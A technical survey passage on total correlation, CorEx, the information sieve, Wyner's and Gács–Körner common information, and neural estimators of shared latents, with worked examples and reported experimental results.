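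Exclusive-or is harder for CorEx, which finds information that observables share. In the earlier case of a third bit that records whether two others differ, no two bits share any information, yet the total correlation is 1 bit. Under the product rule, the log-odds of a two-valued latent are a sum of separate terms for each observable, so the latent can't compute whether two bits differ. Computing this wouldn't help anyway, because the third bit already records it, and a latent that copies that bit explains none of the total correlation. A latent that picks out one of the four possible patterns explains only 0.12 bits. Explaining the whole bit takes a latent with four values, one for each pattern, which makes it a full copy of the data.

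### Anchoring topics to words

When the observables record which words occur in a document, the latents act as topics. Most words are absent from most documents, and Gallagher and colleagues use this to speed up the product rule. They compute the result for an empty document once, then correct it only for the words present in each document. The amount of computation then grows with the number of word occurrences instead of the number of words times the number of documents.

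One study compared CorEx with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model that treats each document as a mixture of topics. When 18,943 articles about disasters were grouped by their main topic, CorEx's clusters were nearly twice as homogeneous as LDA's. CorEx also scored higher on two of three datasets for topic coherence, which is based on how often a topic's top words appear together. LDA's topics were more coherent on the third, a set of 1,237 hospital discharge summaries. CorEx used only the presence of words, while LDA used their counts.

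CorEx can still miss a rare topic because the topic explains little dependence. Anchored CorEx lets a user tie chosen words to a latent by fixing their weights at a value β of at least 1. At β = 2, the latent's information about an anchored word counts twice. For each disease or disaster label, Gallagher and colleagues found the five words with the highest mutual information with the label and anchored them to one topic. They ran the model 30 times with anchors and 30 times without, using the same random starts. On the discharge summaries, anchoring raised the F1 for predicting a disease by about 0.1 on average and by up to 0.3. On the disaster articles, the results were mixed. Since the anchor words were chosen using the labels, a user who has to guess useful words may gain less.

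Anchoring also brings back a trivial solution. A latent that copies one anchored word adds β times the word's entropy to the objective and subtracts the entropy once. For β above 1, the net contribution is positive even if the word is independent of all the others. The objective is then no longer a lower bound on TC(X), and a high score is not evidence of shared structure.

### Linear CorEx for Gaussian data

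Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues (2019), in *Fast structure learning with modular regularization*, adapt the method to continuous data. Each latent is a weighted sum of the observables plus noise, and gradient descent finds the weights that minimize

TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ) + Σ Qᵢ.

The penalty Qᵢ favours modular models, in which each observable has a single latent parent and the latents are independent. "Fast Structure Learning with Modular Regularization" proves that a Gaussian model is modular exactly when TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ) = 0 and TC(Λ|Xi) = 0 for every observable. The second condition rules out observables with more than one latent parent, because two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. In the earlier example, an English written test loads 0.7 on its subject and 0.5 on its format. Among pupils with the same score, those who are better at English tend to be worse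 at written tests. The correlation between the two latents given the score is −0.57, which makes TC(Λ|Xi) about 0.28 bits. A tree cannot include such an observable, but linear CorEx can still return a model that does, with a penalty.

They choose Qᵢ so that the final objective depends only on the correlations between observables and latents and can be computed without inverting a matrix. The computation per step again grows linearly with the number of observables. Surprisingly, the search worked worse when the correlations were very strong, which they attribute to sharp local minima. To address this, they mix noise into the data and train the model in seven rounds. Each later round continues from the previous weights with less noise, and the last uses none.

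More observables can make the structure easier to find. Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues simulated 300 samples from 64 latents, where the noise in each observable had ten times the variance of the signal. Two observables with the same parent then correlate only 0.09, barely more than the sampling error of 0.06, so pairwise distances are almost useless. But the average of 100 such observables correlates 0.95 with their parent. Their lower bound implies that with 300 samples, no method can reliably recover the groups from fewer than 576 observables. As the number of observables grew, only linear CorEx approached perfect recovery. It also improved with more observables when they correlated the latents or gave observables extra parents. Ver Steeg and Galstyan reported in an earlier draft, *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality* (2017), that latent tree learning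 was clearly better with few observables.

The fitted model also estimates the covariance matrix, which is useful when there are fewer samples than observables. Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues tested this on 51 public datasets of that kind, scoring each estimate by the likelihood it gave to held-out data. Linear CorEx was best on 32, and the Ledoit–Wolf method, which shrinks the sample covariances towards a simpler matrix, was best on 18. On weekly returns of 1,491 American stocks, linear CorEx consistently gave the best predictions for the following 26 weeks. The researchers also ran it on 518 brain images with 148,262 points each, but training was unstable until they smoothed the images. The objective has many local optima, so the method has no theoretical guarantee.

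Researchers still use these tools. *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* (2025) scores data against properties written in ordinary language and uses linear CorEx to group the properties into latent factors. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) uses TC(X|Λ) as a test instead of an objective, checking whether a neural network's latent representation has captured the dependence in a system of many interacting particles.

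### Data that change over time

Correlations between stocks can change within weeks, which leaves few samples for each period. *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* (Harutyunyan, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) fits a linear CorEx model to each period and penalizes changes in the model's weights between consecutive periods. The penalty has one form for sudden changes and another for gradual ones.

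The penalty alone achieved little. Even with identical weights in every period, the estimated covariances differ because they also depend on correlations computed from each period's few samples. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore included samples from the other periods in each period's estimates, weighting a sample d periods away by β^d, with β between 0 and 1. The extended method, T-CorEx, described the correlations in held-out data better than its competitors when samples were very scarce. It handles 100,000 variables in under an hour on an ordinary computer. In their speed test, one competing method ran out of memory at 2,048 variables.

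### Extracting one latent at a time

In *The Information Sieve*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015) search for latents one at a time instead of jointly. They first find the two-valued latent that explains the most dependence and round it to a deterministic function of the data. They then replace each observable with a remainder that is independent of the latent but, together with it, still determines the original value. They repeat the search on the remainders until a new latent explains no more dependence.

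For the three sensors, the first latent is the majority vote, which explains 0.691 of the 0.731 bits. The remainder for each sensor is whether it agreed with the majority. This is independent of the vote, and the two together determine the report. The remainders have a total correlation of 0.040 bits because at most one sensor can be in the minority, so if one is, the others are not. This is exactly the residual dependence that the vote leaves. In general, with perfect remainders,

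TC(X) = TC(remainders) + [TC(X) − TC(X|Λ)],

so no dependence disappears or gets counted twice between steps.

In a demonstration, Ver Steeg and Galstyan mixed three independent binary signals into four observables. The sieve recovered the signals in three steps and then stopped. A perfect remainder may need many more values than the original observable, which makes its marginals hard to estimate from a limited sample. So Ver Steeg and Galstyan allow only one extra value per step and accept that some information about the latent leaks into the remainder. Ver Steeg later called the discrete sieve impractical for most real problems.

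*Sifting Common Information from Many Variables* (2016) presents a practical way to run the sieve and contrasts it with principal component analysis, which looks for the components that explain the most variance. A very noisy observable that is unrelated to the rest can dominate a principal component, but it doesn't affect the sieve because it contributes no dependence. The linear sieve is fast and works well for the first few latents, though Ver Steeg notes that numerical errors build up after many steps. He also describes the sieve's search as the dual of the one that defines Wyner's common information, which minimizes the rate while requiring zero residual dependence. The sieve instead limits the latent and minimizes the residual dependence.

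## Wyner's common information and how to compute it

In 1975, Aaron Wyner defined the common information of two observables as the lowest rate of any exact latent, meaning one that leaves no residual dependence:

C(X1;X2) = min I(X;Λ), over all latents with TC(X|Λ) = 0.

Two years earlier, Péter Gács and János Körner had proposed a stricter measure of what two variables share,

K(X1;X2) = max H(Λ), over all Λ with Λ = f(X1) = g(X2).

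Here f and g are functions, so someone who sees only one observable can compute Λ with certainty. Mutual information lies between the two measures:

K(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C(X1;X2).

The first inequality holds because any Λ that each observable determines on its own satisfies I(X1;X2) = H(Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ), and the last term is never negative. The second holds because, for any exact latent Λ, X2 is informative about X1 only through Λ, so I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;Λ). This is at most I(X1,X2;Λ), since one observable has no more information about Λ than both together.

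The chain rule for mutual information gives the size of the second gap. For an exact latent,

I(X;Λ) = I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

The last two terms are the stochastic redundancy errors. Wyner's measure therefore exceeds the mutual information by the smallest total redundancy error that an exact latent can have. Natural latents are the case where this total is small. If the total is zero, all three measures are equal. This happens exactly when each observable consists of a shared part V and a private part, with the private parts independent given V. Karakasis and Saad give this condition, which Wyner credited to M. Kaplan. When it fails, both inequalities are strict. The earlier toy case, where X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C), meets the condition, and all three measures are 1 bit.

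Wyner's measure also gives a limit on data compression in the Gray–Wyner network. In this network, an encoder takes a long sequence of pairs and sends data to two receivers, one of which must recover only the X1 values and the other only the X2 values. A common link reaches both receivers, and each also has a private link. The total rate must be at least H(X1, X2) bits per pair. Sending everything over the common link achieves this total, but then each receiver gets data it doesn't need. Wyner proved that C(X1;X2) is the lowest rate on the common link when the total is at its minimum. The common link then carries a description of Λ, and the private links carry the remaining H(X1|Λ) and H(X2|Λ) bits.

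### Two bits that disagree 10% of the time

Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that differ in 10% of cases. Their mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The Gács–Körner measure is zero because any Λ that always equals both f(X1) and g(X2) must be constant. X1 = 0 can occur with either X2 = 0 or X2 = 1, so g(0) and g(1) must both equal f(0).

Wyner's optimal latent is a hidden fair bit that each observable reports with an independent error rate a. The observables differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so

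2a(1 − a) = 0.1, which gives a = ½(1 − √0.8) ≈ 0.053.

A report with this error rate has an entropy of 0.298 bits given the hidden bit. The joint entropy of the observables is 1.469 bits, so the rate is 1.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits. In the Gray–Wyner network, the common link would carry 0.873 bits per pair and each private link 0.298 bits.

This latent is not a function of the data. If both observables are 0, the latent is 0 with probability 0.997, and if they differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, someone who sees both observables still has 0.127 bits of uncertainty about it.

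That randomness lowers the rate. A latent computed from the data sorts the four outcomes into classes. The outcomes (0, 0) and (1, 1) cannot share a class, because the observables would be dependent within it, and neither can (0, 1) and (1, 0). The best remaining option is to copy one observable, which gives a rate of 1 bit. The hidden bit has a lower rate because it retains less of the detail in X1 that X2 doesn't share.

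Xu, Liu and Chen (2013), in *Wyner's Common Information*, extend this result to any number of reports on one hidden bit, with independent errors and equal error rates. The hidden bit is always the exact latent with the lowest rate, even if the bit is biased. For the three noisy sensors, Wyner's common information is therefore the coin's rate, 0.862 bits.

### Gaussian observables

For two Gaussian observables with a positive correlation ρ, Xu and colleagues derive

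C(X1;X2) = ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)].

The mutual information is ½ log₂[1/(1 − ρ²)], so the gap is log₂(1 + ρ). Both measures grow without limit as ρ approaches 1, but the gap stays below 1 bit. The Gács–Körner measure is zero for every ρ below 1, because a nonconstant shared variable would require perfectly correlated functions of X1 and X2, and no functions of two Gaussian variables correlate more strongly than the variables themselves.

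Wyner's criterion also settles a choice that the Gaussian assumption left open. A Gaussian latent with correlations a and b to the two observables is exact whenever ab = ρ, and its rate is

½ log₂[(1 − ρ²)/((1 − a²)(1 − b²))].

The rate is lowest at a = b = √ρ, which gives the latent that Suppes and Zanotti chose. As a approaches 1, Λ becomes a copy of X1 and the rate goes to infinity.

### Why the measure grows with more observables

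Liu, Xu and Chen (2010), in *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables*, extend Wyner's definition to any number of observables by requiring Λ to make all of them independent. They prove that adding an observable never lowers the common information. For example, the best latent for four observables also makes any three of them independent, and it carries no more information about the three than about the four.

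In the earlier example, U, V and T are independent fair bits, with X1 = (U, V), X2 = (V, T) and X3 = (T, U). Wyner's measure is 1 bit for each pair of observables but 3 bits for all three. The Gács–Körner measure falls from 1 bit for each pair to 0 for all three, since no bit appears in every observable. For more than two observables, Wyner's measure is therefore better understood as the amount of information needed to explain their dependence than as the amount they all share.

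The measure can also grow only modestly. With the noisy sensors, it rises from 0.742 bits for two sensors to 0.862 bits for three, and it can never exceed 1 bit because all the sensors report the same coin.

With more than two observables, Wyner's measure can be smaller than the total correlation. Three identical fair bits have a total correlation of 2 bits, but a 1-bit latent explains all of it. If we split the observables into two groups, the mutual information between the groups still never exceeds Wyner's measure.

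### Factoring the probability table

As in the argument about rank, each value of an exact latent contributes one piece of the joint probability table, which has a row for each value of X1. Each piece is a column times a row, both without negative entries. Conversely, any way of writing the table as a sum of such pieces defines an exact latent, so finding an exact latent is a nonnegative matrix factorization.

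The two bits have a joint probability table with rows (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45). The hidden bit splits this table into a piece with rows (0.4486, 0.025) and (0.025, 0.0014) and the mirror image of that piece. Within each piece, the two diagonals have equal products, as independence requires.

Many factorizations usually exist, and Wyner's problem is to find the one with the lowest rate, which need not have the fewest pieces. With three or more observables, Kruskal's condition can guarantee that the factorization with a given number of pieces is unique, but one with more pieces could still have a lower rate.

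The rate is a convex function of P(Λ|X), but the set of exact latents isn't convex, so an average of two exact latents need not be exact. For the two bits, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2 are both exact. Their average is a latent that copies one of the two bits, chosen by a fair coin toss that isn't recorded. Its piece for Λ = 0 has rows (0.45, 0.025) and (0.025, 0), whose diagonal products differ, and the latent leaves 0.004 bits of residual dependence. Because the set isn't convex, a search that only moves downhill can get stuck at a suboptimal latent.

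In *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute Wyner's measure for every table in time polynomial in the table's size. Their proof relies on the fact that the nonzero cells of a piece form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns. All of these cells must also be nonzero in the full table.

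In a table with n rows, each with d nonzero cells, where all nonzero cells are equally likely, a latent that copies X1 carries log₂ n bits. If no rectangle of nonzero cells has more than d cells, at most d outcomes remain possible once Λ is known, so any latent needs at least log₂(nd) − log₂ d = log₂ n bits and the copy is optimal. If a larger rectangle exists, some latent needs fewer bits. Computing Wyner's measure would therefore determine whether the table contains such a rectangle, an NP-complete problem.

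In their smallest example, the table has rows (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1), all divided by 6. The first two columns form a rectangle of four nonzero cells, one more than either row has. Moving half of their probability into a separate piece gives a latent with three equally likely values and a rate of 0.918 bits, compared with 1 bit for a copy of X1.

The theorem also rules out approximations with errors of up to 1/(8N²) bits for a table with N nonzero cells, which is about 0.00001 bits when N is 100. It is an open question whether a fast algorithm could guarantee an accuracy of, say, 0.01 bits on every table.

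### Solving a relaxed problem

Huang and El Gamal (2024), in *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering*, present two solvers, each of which relaxes a different requirement. The bipartite solver tolerates a little residual dependence:

minimize I(X;Λ) subject to I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε.

This is the frontier between rate and residual dependence that Sula and Gastpar studied. Charging for the residual dependence instead of limiting it, and applying the identity for residual dependence, turns the objective into

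I(X;Λ) − κ[I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ)].

The constant κ is below 1, and values closer to 1 tolerate less residual dependence. (In terms of the earlier price β on the rate, κ = 1/(1 + β).) The objective is the difference of two convex functions. In each round, the solver replaces the function being subtracted with its tangent at the current latent, which leaves a convex problem with an explicit solution:

P_new(Λ|x) ∝ P(Λ) × [P(x1|Λ)/P(x1)]^κ × [P(x2|Λ)/P(x2)]^κ.

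The solver then recomputes P(Λ) and P(xᵢ|Λ) from the new latent and repeats. By Bayes' rule, the latent's update is the same as CorEx's product rule for a single latent, with every weight equal to κ. A weight below 1 reduces each observable's influence on the latent, which limits the rate.

For the two bits with κ = 0.9, we start from a fair latent that agrees with each observable 70% of the time. If both observables are 1, the odds that Λ = 1 become (0.7/0.3)^1.8 ≈ 4.6, and if they differ, the odds are even. After one round, the latent agrees with each observable 78.9% of the time. This rises to 87.3% and 92.3% over the next two rounds and converges to 94.5%. The final latent has a rate of 0.852 bits and leaves 0.001 bits of dependence, while Wyner's has a rate of 0.873 bits and leaves none.

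Huang and El Gamal show that no round of the bipartite solver raises the objective, and conclude that the solver converges to a local stationary point. This point may not be the best solution. For example, if the solver starts from an exact copy of X1, every update returns the same copy. At κ = 0.9, the copy has an objective of −0.378, which is worse than the −0.392 of the latent above. Huang and El Gamal therefore ran each solver from 25 random starts for each of the 20 settings in their tests.

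With more than two observables, the bipartite solver limits the dependence between the two sides of every possible split. It also stores P(Λ|X) for every combination of observed values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of observables. The variational solver avoids this by choosing the tables P(Xi|Λ), as in a latent class model. The observables are then exactly independent given Λ, but the model's joint distribution can differ from the true one, so the solver penalizes the KL divergence between them. It updates one observable's table at a time, and its storage grows only linearly with the number of observables. It is also guaranteed to converge only to local stationary points.

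Huang and El Gamal first tested the solvers on known distributions, in which a hidden variable had eight equally likely values and each observable had 16. In the easier test, every observed value came from only one hidden value, so the Gács–Körner measure, the mutual information and Wyner's measure were all 3 bits. With two observables, both solvers found latents with this rate and almost no residual dependence. The variational solver needed 256 parameters and the bipartite solver needed 2,048. An earlier gradient-based solver by Sula and Gastpar left noticeable dependence and took up to about a hundred times as long.

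In the harder test, each observable had a 10% chance of taking a value that belonged to the neighbouring hidden value. The bipartite solver did better than the variational one, reaching about 2.6 bits with residual dependence close to zero. The hidden variable itself has a rate of 2.92 bits in this test, so the lower figure probably comes from the dependence that the relaxed constraint allows rather than from a better exact latent.

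They then used the solvers to cluster unlabelled data with several kinds of measurement per item, treating the cluster as Λ. Neural networks first compressed each kind of measurement, and every method was given the correct number of clusters. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Dataset | Bipartite | Variational | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-fly embryos, images and text | 97% | 96% | 92% |
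| Photographs of objects, three feature types | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| Photographs of objects, five feature types | 79% | 76% | 77% |
| Consumer videos | 28% | 29% | 28% |
| Clothing images | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Apart from the fruit-fly data, the gains are at most two percentage points. Four of the five other methods were not designed for clustering and needed a separate clustering step. The new methods also trained their networks to match measurements of the same item, so the results are only indirect evidence for Wyner's objective. Going from three to five feature types raised the bipartite solver's training time from 435 to 1,662 seconds, but the variational solver's only from 402 to 431.

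### Common entropy

Common entropy, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, replaces the rate with the entropy of the latent:

G(X1;X2) = min H(Λ), over all latents with TC(X|Λ) = 0.

Since I(X;Λ) never exceeds H(Λ), common entropy is at least as large as Wyner's measure. For the two bits, common entropy is 0.991 bits. The latent that attains it is lopsided, like the one for two sensors. It takes one of its two values with probability 4/9 and has a rate of 0.948 bits, compared with 0.873 for Wyner's hidden bit.

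The difference matters when two people have to generate the observables separately. Suppose Alice must produce X1 and Bob X2, with the correct joint distribution, from a shared random message and private coin flips. To generate one pair exactly, they need a message with an average length of at least G bits and less than G + 1. Wyner's measure is the number of shared bits they need per pair to generate a long sequence whose distribution only has to be approximately correct.

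Generating several pairs together can also reduce the latent entropy needed per pair for exact generation. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which two bits are never both 1 and the other three outcomes are equally likely. The common entropy of one pair is 0.918 bits, so generating two pairs separately takes 1.837 bits, but a joint latent for both needs only 1.753. They prove that the entropy per pair never falls below Wyner's measure, however long the sequence. For the earlier example of a fair bit and a copy that is sometimes blank, it falls to Wyner's measure.

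For common entropy, even the objective is nonconvex, because entropy is a concave function of the latent's probabilities. Bruno and Vaccaro prove that computing common entropy is NP-hard too. They needed a different construction, because a large rectangle that lowers the rate may not lower the entropy. In their example with two rows, the latent with a rate of 0.918 bits has an entropy of 1.585 bits, but the common entropy is still 1 bit, the entropy of a copy of X1.

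## Neural networks that estimate common information

The solvers for Wyner's measure start from a table of probabilities. Photographs and sound recordings have far too many possible values for such a table, so researchers instead train neural networks on paired samples, such as two photographs of one scene, to approximate the conditional distributions.

Papers on these networks often treat three claims as one: that the shared latent is useful for some task, that the real observables are independent given it, and that the network correctly measures how much they share. Each claim needs separate evidence. For example, a latent that copies all of one photograph makes a pair of photographs independent given the latent and would be useful for many tasks, but its information content is a poor measure of how much the two photographs share.

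### From Wyner's definition to a loss function

In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network turns an observation into a distribution over latent values, usually a Gaussian, and a decoder network turns a value drawn from that distribution back into an observation. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus the rate, which is the average KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from a fixed prior.

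Ryu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Wyner VAE*, use three latents: a shared Λ, and private latents U1 and U2 for whatever is peculiar to each observable. The decoder for X1 receives only Λ and U1, and the decoder for X2 only Λ and U2. Because the model draws U1 and U2 independently, the pairs it generates are always independent given Λ. The starting point is to minimize

KL[P(X) P(Λ|X) ‖ p(Λ) p(X1|Λ) p(X2|Λ)] + λ I(X;Λ),

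where the lower-case p's belong to the model. As in expectation–maximization, the best model for a given encoder brings the divergence down to TC(X|Λ). With unlimited networks, this is therefore the earlier objective of residual dependence plus a price on the rate, and the price is λ.

Nobody can compute either term for images, so Ryu and colleagues replace both with upper bounds. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

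reconstruction error + (1 + λ)R + R₁ + R₂,

where R is the rate of Λ, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of the private latents. A bit that only X1 needs costs 1 + λ in Λ but 1 in U1. A bit that both observables need costs 1 + λ in Λ but 2 if each private latent holds a copy. For λ between 0 and 1, the cheapest arrangement puts shared bits in Λ and private bits in U1 and U2. At λ = 0 there is no reason to keep private detail out of Λ, and above 1 even shared bits are cheaper in the private latents. Partly shared information leaves sooner, as in the Gaussian case, where the ideal Λ is already constant once the price reaches the correlation.

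The encoder for Λ takes both observables as input. To generate X2 from X1 alone, Ryu and colleagues train another encoder that takes only X1, keeping the decoders fixed.

### Raising the penalty

Their most informative test pairs images of handwritten digits so that the second digit is always one more than the first, with 9 followed by 0. The handwriting in the two images is unrelated, so as long as the digits are legible, each image determines the other's digit and nothing else about it. All three measures of common information therefore equal log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

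The table shows averages over repeated training runs, with information converted to bits. Accuracy is how often a separate classifier identified the generated second image as the right digit. Variance is measured at each pixel across images generated from the same input, so a higher value means more varied handwriting.

| λ | Estimated I(X;Λ) | Right digit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7 | 98.0% | 0.025 |
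| 0.05 | 48.4 | 97.5% | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 35.4 | 91.3% | 0.045 |
| 0.15 | 28.5 | 84.9% | 0.048 |
| 0.20 | 23.1 | 79.9% | 0.049 |

As λ rises, handwriting moves out of Λ and into the private latents, as intended, but Λ also starts to lose the digit. At λ = 0.20, a fifth of the generated digits are wrong, although the estimate is still seven times the true value. The ideal solution for this λ would keep the whole digit and nothing else in Λ, so the problem comes from the training or the networks rather than from Wyner's definition.

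The model gave real second images the highest likelihood at λ = 0.10, which is good evidence that a moderate penalty helps generation. The advantage over simpler models is less clear. A conditional autoencoder, which generates the second image from the first without a shared latent, got 97.7% of digits right with a variance of 0.040. This tradeoff is similar to the one in the table, though the autoencoder's likelihood was somewhat worse than the best Wyner model's. On celebrity photographs paired with lists of 40 attributes, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 made the generated faces more varied and left the accuracy of predicted attributes at 89.3%.

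### Asking two encoders to agree

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, start from the other measure. Gács and Körner's shared variable must be an exact function of each observable. Kleinman and colleagues allow the functions to be random and require that the two encoders assign the same distribution to Λ,

q(Λ|x1) = q(Λ|x2),

for every pair (x1, x2) that can occur. Among such latents, they look for the one with the largest I(Xi;Λ).

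This condition makes the stochastic redundancy errors zero. If Λ comes from the first encoder, X2 adds no information about it once X1 is known. Because the second encoder gives the same distribution, X1 also adds none once X2 is known. Either observable exactly determines the distribution q(Λ|xi), so Λ can't carry more information than the Gács–Körner measure allows, even though the encoders are random.

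In practice, Kleinman and colleagues penalize the KL divergence between the two encoders instead of forcing it to zero, which makes a large difference for noisy data. For example, the two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time have a Gács–Körner measure of zero. If each encoder reports its own bit with 90% accuracy, the encoders' output distributions are identical when the bits agree and diverge by 2.54 bits when they don't, for an average of 0.254 bits. With the paper's penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.025 bits, while Λ carries 0.531 bits about the observable it came from. The training objective can therefore favor a latent that the exact definition forbids.

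Their model also has private latents. They penalize the private rates with a weight of 10 and the shared rate with a weight of 0.1, because otherwise the private latents could hold all the information. They prove that sufficiently flexible networks recover the common information, but the theorem assumes a private weight below 1 and a shared weight of 0, so it doesn't cover the settings in the experiments.

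The Wyner loss does not measure whether Λ can be recovered from one observable, and the Gács–Körner loss does not measure the dependence that remains given Λ. The two losses can therefore favor different latents, as in an example from Kleinman and colleagues where each observable is a fair bit C plus a little noise, and the two noises are correlated. The Gács–Körner latent is C, which carries 1 bit, however strong the correlation. The observables are still dependent given C because their noises are correlated, so a latent that removes all the dependence must also carry information about the noise.

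### Compression as a test

A shared latent should reduce the number of bits needed to compress related images. David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved that if the receiver already has X2, an encoder that has never seen X2 can describe a long sequence of X1 values with H(X1|X2) bits per value. For the two bits that disagree 10% of the time, that is 0.469 bits instead of 1.

*Neural Distributed Image Compression using Common Information* (Mital, Özyılkan and colleagues, 2021) applies this to pairs of street photographs from two cameras on a car. The receiver has the left image and computes Λ from it. The right camera sends a compressed private code, which a decoder combines with Λ to rebuild the right image. During training, the receiver must also rebuild the left image from Λ and a private latent, and the loss penalizes the rate of Λ.

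At low bit rates, the method clearly beat codecs that ignore the left image, and it also beat an earlier neural method that uses it. This shows that Λ is useful, but not that it is common information in either sense. Λ is an exact function of the left image, but nothing requires the right image to determine it, and Mital and colleagues acknowledge that one image can't in general supply the true common variable reliably. What Λ contains also changed with the bit budget, even though the dependence between the photographs stayed the same. Λ mostly held colours and textures, and it held less definite detail when the right camera could send more.

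De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, build the whole three-channel network, with tasks such as recognising objects in place of the two receivers' images. Apart from the errors on the tasks, they minimize

w R₀ + R₁ + R₂,

where R₀ is the rate of the common channel and R₁ and R₂ are the private rates. This is the rate part of the Wyner autoencoder's loss, with w = 1 + λ. At w = 1 it is the total sent to one device that performs both tasks. At w = 2 it is the total sent to two devices that perform one task each, since both need the common channel. Just as Wyner's measure is the least that the common channel can carry while the first total is optimal, the Gács–Körner measure is the most it can carry while the second is. Values of w between 1 and 2 trade one total against the other.

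For a device that performs both tasks, the network needed 82% fewer bits than separate codecs, averaged over quality levels and three sets of vision experiments. But the saving varies widely, and was 19% at one street-scene setting where all the codecs performed about equally well.

### Comparing the estimates with known values

Nobody knows the true common information for real photographs, so estimates can be checked directly only on constructed datasets. Kleinman and colleagues used the image collections 3dShapes and dSprites to render pairs of simple scenes that shared some properties while the rest varied independently. De Andrade and colleagues coloured handwritten digits and set two tasks, recognising the digit and recognising the colour. All values in the table are in bits, and ranges cover different penalties or compression settings.

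| Data | True value | Rate or estimate for the shared latent |
|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs, Ryu and colleagues | 3.32 | 23.1–59.7 |
| 3dShapes: size, shape, angle | 8.91 | 15.0 |
| dSprites: shape, size, angle | at most 9.49 | 9.57 |
| One colour for each digit | 3.32 | 9.0–15.8 |
| Several colours for each digit | 1.40 to 3.32 | 5.1–11.0 |
| Colour independent of digit | 0 | 0.02–0.07 |

The fifth row gives a range for the true value because Wyner's common information could be anywhere from 1.40 bits, the mutual information, to 3.32 bits, the information in a latent that copies the digit.

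Most of the estimates are far too high, and they don't rank the datasets reliably. The fourth and fifth rows share three compression settings besides the lightest. At two of these, the common channel carried more when each digit had several colours than when it had one. Even the near-zero result in the last row is weaker than it looks. The model's two encoders each propose a common code, and the channel keeps only the entries on which they agree. This tended to leave the channel almost empty, so de Andrade and colleagues set w to 0.1 in these tests, far below the range from 1 to 2 where the theory applies.

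Private detail in Λ explains part of the excess, but the rate can be too high even without it. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with variance 1, and an encoder places the ten digits at ten points on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around each. If the points also have variance 1, the rate is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, although the coordinate contains no information beyond the digit. The rate would equal the information only if the latent values as a whole followed the prior. The estimate that Ryu and colleagues use also assumes that they do. Kleinman and colleagues warn that their rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information, because the encoder is an approximation.

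They obtained better estimates by training a classifier to predict each true property from the latent, which gives a lower bound on the information in Λ. For 3dShapes, the bounds for size, shape and angle add up to 8.54 of the 8.91 bits, and Λ revealed essentially nothing about the three private colours, which is strong evidence of a correct separation. For dSprites, the bounds add up to only 6.87 bits, so the rate of 9.57 was close to the true value by luck. Some of the shapes look the same after certain rotations, so no encoder could fully recover their angle. The classifier needs the true properties as labels, which an analyst with unlabelled photographs doesn't have.

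The true common information of a test case can be easy to get wrong. Ryu and colleagues also test their model on pairs of ten-dimensional vectors, and describe a label with five equally likely values, worth 2.32 bits, as the common information. The label picks either the centre or one of the four corners of a square. The first vector depends on the point's horizontal position and the second on its vertical position. At the corners, these positions are independent of each other, so the vectors share only whether the point is the centre, which is 0.722 bits. The vectors are independent given the label, but it isn't the lowest-rate latent that makes them so.

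### Independence in the model and in the data

A decoder that treats the observables separately guarantees independence only for the pairs the model generates. Real pairs can remain dependent given the encoder's Λ. Huang and El Gamal's variational solver allows the same mismatch, but they could measure it on known distributions.

The Wyner autoencoder's loss is derived from a divergence that is never smaller than the residual dependence, TC(X|Λ). The loss computed in training is this upper bound plus the entropy of the data, which is unknown for images, so a low loss doesn't show how much dependence is left. The accuracy of generated digits doesn't show this either, because a model can produce the right digit while missing a similarity in slant or thickness. A direct test would check whether X1 still helps to predict X2 once Λ is known.

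The codec experiments come closer to measuring residual dependence, because with ideal lossless codes the total rate R₀ + R₁ + R₂ exceeds the rate of a single joint code by exactly that amount. On synthetic data, at similar error, de Andrade and colleagues needed 10.47 bits per element with separate codes, 8.10 with a joint code and 8.37 with three channels at w = 1. The common channel removed nearly 90% of the excess of separate codes over the joint code. On street scenes, it removed 44% in the setting with the 19% saving. Both figures are rough, because real codecs waste bits. For instance, the separate and joint codes for the synthetic data differ by 2.37 bits, whereas ideal codes would differ by the true mutual information, which is 1.32 bits.

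### Leakage and identifiability

Private information can end up in the shared latent, and shared information can end up in a private one. Karakasis and Saad call the first problem leakage, which happens when the decoder needs private detail for reconstruction. A separate private latent removes that need, but it can reconstruct its observable alone, and the model can then leave Λ unused. They describe this second problem in VCCA-private, an earlier autoencoder that infers the shared latent from one observable. Its designers tried to discourage the problem by randomly blanking parts of the latents during training, but this doesn't guarantee separation. When Ryu and colleagues ran VCCA-private on their digit pairs, only 59.6% of the generated digits were right. The problem was much smaller in the 3dShapes test, where the private latents contained 0.19 to 0.37 bits about each shared property.

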